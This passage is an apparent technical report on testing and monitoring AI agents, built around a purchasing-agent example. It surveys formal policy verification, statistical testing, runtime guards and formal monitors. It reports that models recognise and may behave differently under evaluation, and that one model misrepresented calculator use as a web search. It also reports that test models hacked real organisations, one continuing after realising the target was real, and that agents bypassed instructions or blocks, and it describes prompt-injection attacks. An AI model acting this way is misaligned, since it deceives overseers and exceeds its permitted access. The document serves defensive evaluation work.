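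Other requirements have no structural form. For example, no arrangement of steps guarantees that the purchasing agent treats small suppliers fairly. A designer could withhold each supplier's size from the agent, but the model might infer it from the company's name or the quality of its website. Somebody would have to compare the agent's choices over many orders to find out whether it treats small suppliers fairly.

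### Policies proved beforehand

The company can write the rules for the agent's actions in advance, even if nobody can predict its plans. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) verifies a policy before the agent runs and then applies it to each proposed action, whatever plan the action belongs to.

A user begins with a request in ordinary language, such as "no order above 5,000 euros without approval". A language model turns it into a short program and a list of formal conditions. The system then looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them, for instance whether the limit includes tax. Next it generates test cases and revises the program until they pass or it runs out of attempts. Finally, a separate verifier tries to prove a statement of this form:

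$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\; p\; \{C_{\text{post}}\}$$

This means if the conditions $C_{\text{pre}}$ hold when program $p$ starts, the conditions $C_{\text{post}}$ will hold when it finishes. For the purchasing rule, $C_{\text{pre}}$ could require the amount to be a positive number and the approval to be yes or no. $C_{\text{post}}$ would require the program to return "allow" only if the amount is at most 5,000 or the approval is yes. If the proof fails, the verifier returns an error or a counterexample, and the model tries again.

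Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on a benchmark of attacks against agents. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, an average of 51.9 percent of attacks succeeded without a defence. With VeriGuard, none succeeded, and the agent completed 63.3 percent of its tasks. A simpler guard, in which a language model judged each action directly, also stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 40.2 percent of its tasks. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attacks stopped succeeding before they added the formal proof, so the attack results cannot show how much the proof contributes to security.

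Dantas and colleagues note that this approach works only if the policy is finite and written beforehand. However rigorous the proof, a rule about single orders will miss a purchase split into two orders.

The formal conditions may also not match what the user meant. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal language. Its output was valid in form 96.1 percent of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8 percent of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2 percent of the time. Purchasing rules may well be easier to translate than planning problems, but a verifier can still prove that a program satisfies the wrong conditions. Miculicich and colleagues say that the user has to check the conditions by hand.

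The proved program can also allow the wrong order if it receives the wrong values. In VeriGuard's experiments, a language model extracted the values for the policy from the agent's data. If it extracted 4,800 euros instead of 48,000, the program would apply the policy correctly to the wrong total and allow an order that it should have blocked. Where the order form has a field for the total, the company can prevent this error by passing that number directly to the program.

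## Testing the agent before deployment

A tester can find out that a language model sometimes reads 48,000 euros as 4,800, which no proof about a policy program can reveal. The tester gives the agent a few hundred quotes with known totals, lets it order from a dummy supplier and counts the errors. The share of quotes it misreads is an estimate of how often the agent makes this mistake on similar quotes.

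Any set of trial runs gives an estimate of how often a behaviour occurs under the conditions the testers chose. The estimate varies by chance, depending on which requests are chosen and how the agent happens to handle each one.

Testing works well for finding common failures. *Beyond Task Success* cites a benchmark of 2,000 test cases on which none of 16 popular agents scored above 60 percent for safety. Those agents date from about 2024, and newer ones may do better. Scores that low can be interpreted without statistics, but a test run with no failures is harder to interpret.

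### The rule of three

Suppose the purchasing agent completes $n$ trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, testers rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

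For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By what statisticians call the rule of three, 3,000 action trials with no failures put the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate at 0.1 percent. The purchasing agent takes 10,000 actions a day, so the company still cannot rule out ten bad actions a day, though the true number may be far lower.

The bound means that an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 percent or more would produce 3,000 clean trials at most 5 percent of the time. The company's confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent should also depend on what it believed before the trials, as in the likelihood-ratio calculation, so it need not be 95 percent.

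A single failure in the 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 4.7/$n$, or 16 bad actions a day. If the developers then repair the fault, they can count the 2,999 clean trials as evidence for the repaired agent only if they assume that the repair changed nothing else.

The company can also use the rule to work out how many trials a target requires. To show that the agent takes fewer than one bad action a day, the company needs 30,000 clean trials. To show that it takes fewer than one a year, the company needs about 11 million, which is three years of the agent's normal work.

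### Why 3,000 trials are usually worth less

The 3,000 actions probably come from far fewer tasks. If the agent takes 15 actions per task, the testers have watched it do 200 tasks. An agent that misreads a price at step 2 will carry the mistake through to step 14, so actions within a task tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the testers have only 200 independent trials, and the bound is 1.5 percent of tasks.

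Memory can also link the tasks. Mirto and colleagues list memory among the reasons an agent's behaviour can drift over time. Testers can make the trials independent again by wiping the agent's notes between them, but this makes the trials less realistic because the deployed agent will have months of notes.

The rule of three applies only to the kind of work the testers sampled. If 2 percent of the purchasing agent's real actions involve foreign currency and it gets one in ten of those wrong, it takes 20 bad actions a day. Testers who used only prices in euros could still record 3,000 clean trials and calculate an upper bound of ten bad actions a day.

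Mirto and colleagues point out that classical software testing assumes a stable environment that testers can reproduce. An agent depends on outside services, changing data and people's replies, and testers have to guess at many of these.

The scoring may also be wrong. If an automatic grader detects only half of the bad orders, the bound doubles to 0.2 percent. *Beyond Task Success* cites research on agent benchmarks in which small design choices caused performance to be misstated by up to 100 percent in relative terms.

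### Very low failure rates

Two 1993 papers on safety-critical software argued that no practical amount of testing can establish a very low failure rate. One, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, considered systems such as aircraft controls, for which the target may be one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate that rate, which would take a thousand machines about 340 years.

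Engineers had hoped to avoid this much testing by running several independently written programs and using the majority output. The benefit depends on the programs' failures being unrelated. Butler and Finelli argued that engineers could not assume this, and that confirming it would take as much testing as before.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered someone who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and sees it run for $t$ hours without a failure. That person should give the program only an even chance of running another $t$ hours without failing. A stronger conclusion requires strong evidence from elsewhere, such as how the engineers built the program, and most of the confidence then rests on that evidence.

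A purchasing agent does not need to be as reliable as an aircraft when it orders toner, because the company can usually return the toner. Emptying the company's main account would be much more serious. To show by testing that this would happen less than once in 100 million actions, the company would need 300 million realistic trials in which it never happened. It would be better to give the agent no access to the account.

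### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

Some of the gap between a small test and a large deployment can be closed by extrapolation. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model will respond to it with the unwanted behaviour. One request may go wrong once in a hundred runs and another once in a million, though both would probably pass a single trial. A large deployment will probably include riskier requests than a small test did, and the method forecasts how much riskier:

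1. Draw test requests from the same distribution as the requests expected in deployment.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability of each one.
3. Take the ten highest and fit a line, on a transformed scale, relating a request's risk to its rarity.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in deployment.

Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ reaches or exceeds. The fitted relation is

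$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where the test data determine $C$ and $k$. The table applies it to invented figures for the purchasing agent, with two measured points instead of ten.

| Rarity of the request | Chance that it leads to a bad order | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| One in 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| One in 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| One in 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |

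Between the two measured rows, $-\ln Q$ falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Multiplying by two-thirds twice more gives the forecasts. If the agent handles 100,000 requests, the company should expect the worst of them to go wrong about one time in eight, although the worst request in its test went wrong only one time in a hundred.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability that any single request would elicit such information among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some were far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model. It also did better than that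 model on multiple-choice questions about power-seeking and similar actions, with an average error of 5 percentage points compared with 12.

These results depend on test and deployment requests coming from the same distribution. That assumption fails if attackers adapt or users find new uses for the system. The test must also sample far enough into the tail for the fitted line to hold. A fit to ten points is sensitive to which requests the testers drew, and the experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000.

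Applying the method to agents would take more computation. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues chose an exact harmful text and read its probability directly from the model. But an agent can make a bad purchase through many different trajectories, so testers would have to run each request repeatedly. Measuring the 0.1 percent in the table would take several thousand runs of that one request.

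### Models that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that the agent behaves in a trial as it would in real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which was which. Given one record of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

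Each closed-source developer's newest model scored highest among its own models. Scores rose from 76 to 89 percent across Anthropic's models, from 76 to 87 percent across Google's and from 78 to 83 percent across OpenAI's. Li and colleagues warn that some of the variation depended on which model had written the records of real use.

Models also bring up being tested without being asked. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 20 percent of cases early in training and 80 percent later. A model that never mentions a test may still have detected it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal signal separating test prompts from ordinary ones in all six open-weight models they examined. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness, and the signal barely predicted which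 responses did.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews conflicting results. In a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. A 2026 study of open-weight reasoning models found small effects at most. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

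A high recognition score therefore makes a pass harder to rely on, though it doesn't invalidate the test. Suppose an unsound purchasing agent recognises the test 80 percent of the time and then behaves like a sound one. It would pass about 91 percent of the time instead of 60 percent, and a pass would raise the company's confidence only from 90 to about 91 percent. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

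Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, since it may take risks if it believes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that an unusual, high-stakes task may itself make a model suspect a test. The result can still be representative if the same task would arouse the same suspicion in deployment.

### Tests built from production traffic

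Testers can remove many of the clues by starting from real work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use of their data. OpenAI picks user messages at random from a recent deployment, keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes the rest. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. Automated graders count misbehaviour in these replies to forecast how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, the same graders count misbehaviour in real traffic to check the forecast.

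The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers froze their forecasts before looking at the production figures, although the forecasts used a method they had changed after the release. They analysed the earlier releases retrospectively.

The simulated traffic resembled real use much more closely than ordinary tests did. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 percent of runs from each group of ordinary tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. On each of the study's three measures of evaluation awareness, the rate in simulated traffic was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in production.

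The forecasts were most useful when the frequency of a misbehaviour changed. When it changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. For the misbehaviours in this group that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covered, the simulation was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the difficult prompts. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

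But on average, the simulation did no better than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. It beat that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories. The simulation therefore seems most useful for warning that a new model's behavior will differ from its predecessor's.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, which is 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

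Such differences are harder to avoid with agents. As in shadow running, a new version of the purchasing agent may ask a supplier a question that has no recorded answer. Letting it ask the real supplier could cause the harm the test was meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools and tested this on about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI employees. The imitating model could consult the original record, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only network services. A separate model tried to pick the real continuation from a pair of one real and one simulated. It chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids and 49.5 percent when it had all of them, about what guessing would produce.

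That test measures whether a simulation looks real, but a realistic-looking simulation can still produce a wrong forecast. Simulations are also likely to miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10 percent chance of containing it.

Outside testers do not have a developer's private traffic, but they can use public data such as WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would misbehave more were correct 63.9 percent of the time. This is better than chance, but WildChat contains chats rather than records of agents at work.

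### What a certificate binds

After testing, the company needs a record of exactly what it tested. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a signed Trust Certificate that lists the limits within which the agent may work, the test scenarios, the result of each, a verdict and the date. The signature ties these to a fingerprint of the agent's code, its model version and the version of the ontology, which is a structured description of the industry's concepts and rules. If any of the three changes, the certificate becomes invalid.

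The test scenarios come from the ontology. For a rule with a numerical limit, the generator adds scenarios just above and just below it, such as orders of 4,999 and 5,001 euros for the purchasing agent. The scheme approves an agent for deployment if it passes at least 95 percent of the scenarios. An authorised person must review the case if the agent passes between 80 and 95 percent, and the scheme blocks the agent if it passes less than 80 percent.

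A pass rate weights every scenario equally, so the purchasing agent could fail 50 of 1,000 scenarios, including every one about payments to strangers, and still meet the 95 percent threshold for approval. The paper describes its thresholds as illustrative, and no agent in its pilot study reached 95 percent.

The scenarios also left much of the law untested. On average they covered 48.3 percent of a list of 125 requirements, while the scheme requires 95 percent. Scenarios built around invented users covered 33.1 percent, but the improvement over a plain prompt was not statistically significant. The ontology also did not help the tests find more planted faults. The system that would run the scenarios and block unapproved agents is still a design. The lead author founded the company that develops the platform.

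One case in the paper shows why local detail matters in testing. An agent running in shadow mode at a Vietnamese bank missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A tester using only English names would not have found the problem.

The signature is evidence of which agent the company tested. It does not guarantee that the test scenarios were realistic, and it does not cover the agent's surroundings. For example, a supplier could redesign its price page overnight while the agent's code, model and ontology stayed the same. The scheme's certificates therefore expire, and deciding how often to retest is part of continuous checking.

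### Tests that reach real systems

Testing an agent before deployment is harmless only in a closed environment, because the agent takes real actions during the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during testing. Anthropic was testing whether its models could break into fictional computer systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing company.

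Anthropic began its review on 23 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity tests that day and identified the three incidents the next day. They involved six of the 141,006 recorded runs that staff had to review. The earliest incidents dated from April, so detection took about three months. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that two of the organisations had not noticed the activity themselves.

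This time, the models mistook real systems for part of the test for most of each run. They had been told that everything around them was simulated. One model recognised that its target was real and continued. Another considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise, and a third concluded that the target was real and stopped. The third was the newest, but Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

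Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. This is the company's judgement of its own tests, and it said it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its account supports the claim of an operational failure, since nobody had confirmed that the environment was closed. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

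The models also ran without the misuse safeguards used in public releases, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do unaided. A test environment may therefore need stronger containment than the released product.

Before the first trial of the purchasing agent, the company should check the design of the test environment as well as the agent's. The company can keep the supplier pages realistic while blocking outgoing connections at the network level and giving the agent credentials that no real supplier accepts. Telling the agent that its orders are simulated is not enough, because a real supplier could still fill any order it received.

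## Checking actions at runtime

Once the purchasing agent has working credentials, real suppliers will fill its orders. An inline runtime check is the company's last chance to stop a bad order before it goes out. The check evaluates one action at a time, though the right decision may depend on what the agent did an hour or a week earlier.

### One order, step by step

Suppose the agent wants to buy office chairs for 6,200 euros and attaches a note that a manager approved the purchase yesterday. An inline guard deals with the order in five steps:

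1. It intercepts the order on its way to the purchasing system and makes the agent wait.
2. It gathers the context: the total, the supplier, earlier orders and any approval on record.
3. It evaluates the company's rules against the order and its context.
4. It allows the order, denies it, rewrites it or escalates it to a person.
5. It logs the order, the rules it applied and its decision, which an investigator may need later.

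The purchasing guard should look for the approval in the approval system, not accept the agent's note as proof. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) describes a similar check in C-Trace, a guard that enforces four rules from European data-protection law. One rule requires a customer's consent before an agent sends marketing email. In the paper's example, a customer writes that they consented yesterday, but C-Trace blocks the email because only the application's own consent form can create a consent record.

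Rewriting an action suits errors that have an obvious fix. C-Trace can remove personal data that a task doesn't need and then check the action again. If the purchasing agent included an employee's date of birth in a delivery request, a guard could delete the date and send the rest. A guard that cut the chair order to 5,000 euros would comply with the spending rule but order too few chairs.

Escalation is for actions that might be fine, depending on what the user wants. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, argue that guards with only two verdicts, safe and unsafe, mix these cases up with harmful ones. Their guard, Safety Sentry, is a language model that chooses between executing an action, asking the user and refusing. It gives each choice a probability. If refusal is the most probable, it refuses. Otherwise it calculates

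$$q = \frac{p_{\text{execute}}}{p_{\text{execute}} + p_{\text{ask}}}$$

and lets the action proceed if $q$ reaches a threshold set by the company. With probabilities of 0.6 for executing, 0.3 for asking and 0.1 for refusing, $q$ is 0.67. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the threshold that best balanced needless questions against missed ones was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system. The same action would therefore prompt a question in the password manager and go straight through in the ticketing system. A company can move the threshold without retraining the guard, and the refusals stay the same.

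### Requirements that a monitor can enforce

Guards of this kind cannot enforce some requirements, however fast or accurate the guards are. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider considered a monitor that watches a program's steps and can stop the program before the next one. He showed that, because the monitor sees only the steps taken so far, it can enforce only requirements whose violation shows in a finite stretch of a single run.

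Let $P$ be the set of runs that satisfy a requirement, $\sigma$ a run and $\sigma_{\le i}$ its first $i$ steps. The condition is

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is an } i \text{ such that } \sigma_{\le i}\,\tau \notin P \text{ for every continuation } \tau.$$

Every run that breaks the requirement reaches a step after which nothing the agent does could correct the violation. Three purchasing rules show how restrictive this condition is.

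The rule "No order above 5,000 euros without approval" satisfies the condition. An agent breaks the rule as soon as it sends such an order without approval, and a later approval doesn't change that. A guard that has access to the order and the approval records can block the order before it is sent.

A runtime guard cannot detect a violation of the rule "Every approved order is eventually paid." If an order is still unpaid after 90 days, the agent might pay on day 91, so no finite record proves a violation. The company can fix this by adding a deadline, such as 30 days, after which the record will show whether the agent broke the rule. Blocking the agent's actions or shutting it down on day 29 still wouldn't get the order paid, but the guard can warn someone in accounts on day 25.

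*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a monitor for agents' tool calls, makes a similar distinction. It blocks an action immediately if the action breaks a prohibition or if something required beforehand hasn't happened. It evaluates an open obligation, such as an unpaid order, only when the run ends. Its rule language can also express obligations with a deadline, counted in steps.

The requirement "comparable suppliers are ranked alike" fails for a different reason. Suppose the agent ranks a small supplier fifth in one run and a large supplier with the same prices and delivery record second in another. Either ranking might be defensible by itself, and the unfairness shows only when someone compares them. In their 2010 paper "Hyperproperties", Michael Clarkson and Schneider gave that name to requirements about sets of runs, which a monitor that watches one run cannot enforce. The company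 could instead give the agent the same quotes twice before launch, changing only the supplier's name, or compare several months of live rankings.

Schneider's monitor can only stop the program. In *Run-Time Enforcement of Nonsafety Policies* (2009), Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker showed that monitors that can also suppress actions or insert their own can enforce some requirements outside Schneider's class. For example, a monitor could hold each approved order until the agent has also submitted the payment, then release the two together. No supplier would receive an order that the agent then failed to pay for, and the rule would need no deadline.

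Holding the order works only if the agent can carry on in the meantime. If the supplier sends its invoice only after receiving the order, the agent has nothing to pay, so the monitor never releases the order. The monitor could instead insert a payment on day 29, but the company would then have to give it access to a bank account and check its payments too. Neither holding orders nor inserting payments helps with the rule on ranking suppliers, because the monitor still sees only one run.

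### Split orders and the guard's memory

A rule that is enforceable in theory can still fail because the guard stores too little information about past actions. Suppose the purchasing agent places three orders of 4,900 euros with the same supplier on one day. One guard compares each order with the 5,000-euro limit, while another applies the limit to the supplier's total over seven days.

| Order | Check on the order alone | Total if this order goes ahead | Check on the total |
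|---|---|---|---|
| First, 4,900 euros | Allow | 4,900 euros | Allow |
| Second, 4,900 euros | Allow | 9,800 euros | Hold for approval |
| Third, 4,900 euros | Allow | 9,800 euros | Hold for approval |

The guard that keeps no record of earlier orders lets 14,700 euros through. The guard that keeps a running total stops the second and third orders, but it can't reverse the first, which was harmless when it was sent. The rule on totals satisfies Schneider's condition because the second order would complete the violation, and the guard can detect this before the order goes out.

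The third row shows 9,800 euros, not 14,700, because the second order never went ahead. C-Trace bases later decisions on an accepted trace, which contains only the actions the guard allowed. It keeps a separate audit trace that also includes the actions the guard blocked. If the purchasing guard counted the two held orders, it would stop the agent from buying 50 euros' worth of envelopes from the same supplier.

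The company has to decide how far back the guard should check and which orders belong together. A seven-day total misses an agent that orders every eight days. It also flags toner on Monday and chairs on Thursday, even though nobody has split an order. If the guard's total resets at the end of each session, an agent that starts a new session for each order will never exceed the limit.

To measure what memory adds to a guard, Kahani and colleagues attacked four agents built on GPT-4o mini, including a retail assistant. Without a guard, the assistant sent marketing email without consent in every attack meant to make it do so. Presidio, a Microsoft tool that checks each message separately for personal data, stopped at most 2 percent of these attacks, because a message with a customer's email address looks the same whether or not the customer consented earlier.

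C-Trace stopped every violation in the tests when it had correct labels for the data in each message and tool call. That result mainly confirms that the rules work as written. When the researchers made the test harder by having the guard miss each label with a probability of 10 percent, up to 12 percent of violations got through. At 50 percent, up to 60 percent did. Adding wrong labels at the 10 percent rate caused false alarms in up to 16 percent of harmless conversations. The purchasing guard can check the total more easily if it is a field in the order form, but it would have the same problem if it had to find the total in the text of an email.

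### Formal monitors

VIGIL checks a wider range of rules about history. It records each tool call as an event with a type, named arguments, an output and a success or failure. A rule then relates events to one another. For an order $e$ above 5,000 euros, the approval rule could be

$$\text{order}(e) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, e' \prec e:\; \text{approval}(e') \,\wedge\, \text{number}(e') = \text{number}(e).$$

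Some earlier event $e'$ must be an approval with the same order number. A solver, a program that finds contradictions between logical statements, tests whether the recorded events contradict the rule and, if they do, identifies the event responsible. The rule language can express the sequence of events and match values, but it can't add up amounts, so the company would still need a separate counter for split purchases.

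Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded agent runs, which they had labelled themselves.

| System | Violations caught, out of 72 | False alarms, out of 80 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec (rules applied at each action) | 34 | 12 |
| Progent (list of permitted tool calls) | 40 | 47 |
| Language model that reads the whole run | 48 | 5 |

Many of these violations depended on earlier events, and VIGIL was built to detect violations of this kind. On two other benchmarks, where violations could usually be detected from a single action, VIGIL's lead over the best rival shrank to 0.3 points or less out of 100 on F1, a score that penalises both missed violations and false alarms. A company whose rules all concern single actions would therefore gain little from this type of monitor.

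VIGIL also detected agents violating the instructions in published skills. Over 216 runs it raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34. In one run, the skill's instructions told the agent to stop if a command-line tool was out of date. The agent's version check did not return the required version, but the agent kept issuing commands. The runs used stand-ins for outside tools, so VIGIL identified the calls it would have blocked but did not have to stop a live call.

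Some of what VIGIL missed happened inside scripts. In one case, a script wrote an archive without encrypting it and immediately deleted the original file, although the rules required a check between those steps. Like Prempti, VIGIL saw only the command that ran the script, but the theory of enforceable requirements assumes that the monitor can see every relevant step.

### Rules in ordinary language

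Most company rules are written in ordinary language and must be translated into a form that a guard can apply. VIGIL uses Claude Opus 4.6 to translate each rule into its formal language, then checks actions without a language model. In one case, the translation dropped the word "bulk" from a rule restricting bulk changes to a calendar, so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving one meeting.

Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, keep the rules in ordinary language. They estimate that New York City's chatbot for businesses was subject to more than 2,000 rules. Putting them all in the agent's instructions would probably not work, because agents follow long lists poorly. In one study they cite, the share of instructions followed fell from above 90 percent with one instruction to below 60 percent with six.

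The VFM checker takes a record of the agent's work and a list of yes-or-no questions. It reads the record once, stores the result and evaluates each question separately against it, so adding a question never changes the answers to the others. On one H100, a high-end chip for running AI models, VFM answered 1,000 questions about a text of roughly 3,000 words in 1.81 seconds, and 30 questions in 0.16 seconds.

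The questions have to be specific. Asking "Does the quantity ordered allow for the number of items in a box?" might have caught the order for 400 toner cartridges, which broke no written rule. "Does this order comply with procurement law?" is too broad, and someone would have to divide it into smaller questions first. VFM can answer "not applicable", but it uses that answer both for rules that don't apply and for questions the record cannot settle. A person may want to look into an unsettled question about a large payment.

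VFM is much less impressive when a missed violation matters. On 50 real telephone calls about insurance benefits, even the best trained versions approved about a fifth of the violations. They were usually confident about these mistakes, so having a person review only the uncertain cases would catch few of them. Pitis and colleagues consider this kind of checker better suited to monitoring and escalation than to enforcing rules on its own.

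VFM did better as a first filter for a larger model. In 543 test conversations, each with about 14 rules, the violated rule was always among the three that VFM ranked as most suspect. The larger model's F1 score was 94.6 when it checked only those three rules and 92.2 when it checked all of them.

### Language models as guards

A language model can also judge an action without a list of rules. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and the next tool call, and to classify the call as safe or unsafe. Some training examples came in groups that shared the same history but had different actions at the risky step. Others showed harmless uses of the same tools. These examples were meant to stop the model from treating a payment as dangerous just because it was a payment.

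StepGuard worked well against prompt injection. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with tasks such as email and banking, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 25.1 to 1.2 percent, while the agent's success on ordinary tasks stayed at about 90 percent. On AgentDyn, which has longer and less predictable tasks, successful attacks fell from 21.2 to 9.3 percent and success on ordinary tasks fell from 73.3 to 66.7 percent. On a third benchmark, which contains openly malicious requests, the guard cut the score for malicious behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks dropped from 70.9 to 52.8 percent.

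The training did not remove the guard's bias against sensitive tools. Zheng and colleagues found that 44 percent of its false alarms were harmless uses of such tools. This is a concern for the purchasing agent, because its job is mostly to spend money.

Safety Sentry chose correctly between executing, asking and refusing for 91.0 percent of actions in its main test, and for 85.4 percent on an email service it hadn't been trained on. It stopped to ask on 16.5 percent of the actions it should have allowed on that service, compared with 5 percent on familiar services. A company with unusual software should expect more interruptions than the main result suggests.

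Chen and colleagues also gave the guard stored notes about the user's preferences, since a cautious user may want to confirm a change that another user has approved in advance. On examples where such a note changed the correct decision, Safety Sentry was right 87.0 percent of the time, compared with 56.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 without special training. Anyone who can write to those notes can try to mislead the guard, so the training data included notes with instructions to ignore a safety rule.

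A guard can have high overall accuracy and still miss unsafe calls. Zheng and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a model designed to moderate chats, on tool calls from AgentDojo, and it classified 73.0 percent correctly. Another chat guard scored 71.1 percent without catching any unsafe calls, because most of the calls were safe. Llama Guard did better on calls from openly malicious requests, scoring 82.2 percent compared with StepGuard's 73.8. A company worried mainly about malicious users might therefore choose a different guard than a company worried about instructions hidden in a supplier's website.

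### Measured delays

The last column of the table shows how many actions the purchasing agent could take in a day, instead of 10,000, if it had to wait that long before each one.

| Guard | Setup | Measured delay | Actions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Trace (fixed rules with memory) | Laptop | 1.8 millionths of a second per event | 10,000 |
| Llama Guard 3 (language model, verdict only) | One A40 GPU | 0.15 s per step | 9,830 |
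| VIGIL (formal monitor) | Server with Intel Xeon processors | 0.27 s per run, after 4.05 s to translate the rules | 9,700, with the rules translated beforehand |
| StepGuard (language model, with explanation) | AgentDojo tasks, every call checked | 0.60 s per call | 9,350 |
| Safety Sentry (language model, with reason or question) | One A40 GPU | 1.57 s per step | 8,460 |
| VFM (1,000 questions in ordinary language) | One H100 GPU | 1.81 s per check | 8,270 |

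These delays come from different machines and tasks, so only the large differences between them are meaningful. Checking fixed rules takes almost no time. But the C-Trace figure covers only the time spent evaluating the rules, so a company that first needed a language model to label the data would have to wait for that model too. VIGIL's figures are averages over whole recorded runs, so a check before each action might take more or less than 0.27 seconds.

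Much of the delay from language-model guards depends on how much they write. On the same GPU, Llama Guard produced 3 tokens (word fragments) per check and Safety Sentry 78. Safety Sentry writes its decision before the question or explanation for the user, so an agent could proceed without waiting for the rest. StepGuard is about the same size as Safety Sentry and writes 196 tokens per check, but it takes less than half as long, presumably because of faster hardware or software. A company would therefore have to time a guard on its own machines.

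The same delay also matters more to a fast agent. StepGuard's checks took 2.5 seconds per task, or 7 percent of the total time. Safety Sentry took 42 percent as long as the agent it was checking, which needed 3.75 seconds per step.

Researchers report a guard's accuracy far more often than its delay. Li and colleagues compared VIGIL's accuracy with that of three other systems but timed only VIGIL. Zheng and colleagues compared StepGuard with eleven other models and timed two of them. Chen and colleagues tested 18 alternatives to Safety Sentry for accuracy, then compared Safety Sentry's speed with Llama Guard's, which was not among the 18. A buyer who wants both figures for the same guard on the same task will often have to measure them.

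### After a block

After an action is denied, the agent's task is still unfinished. StepGuard sends the agent a message asking it to reconsider. With VIGIL, the company can stop the run, ask the user, or restore an earlier state and let the agent make a new plan.

After a guard blocks an action, the agent's new plan may be no better. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that handled transactions, in which a guard blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues call for replication. StepGuard's results on AgentDojo show that a guard can stop most attacks without such a loss, at least when the unsafe action comes from an attacker and the user's task doesn't need it.

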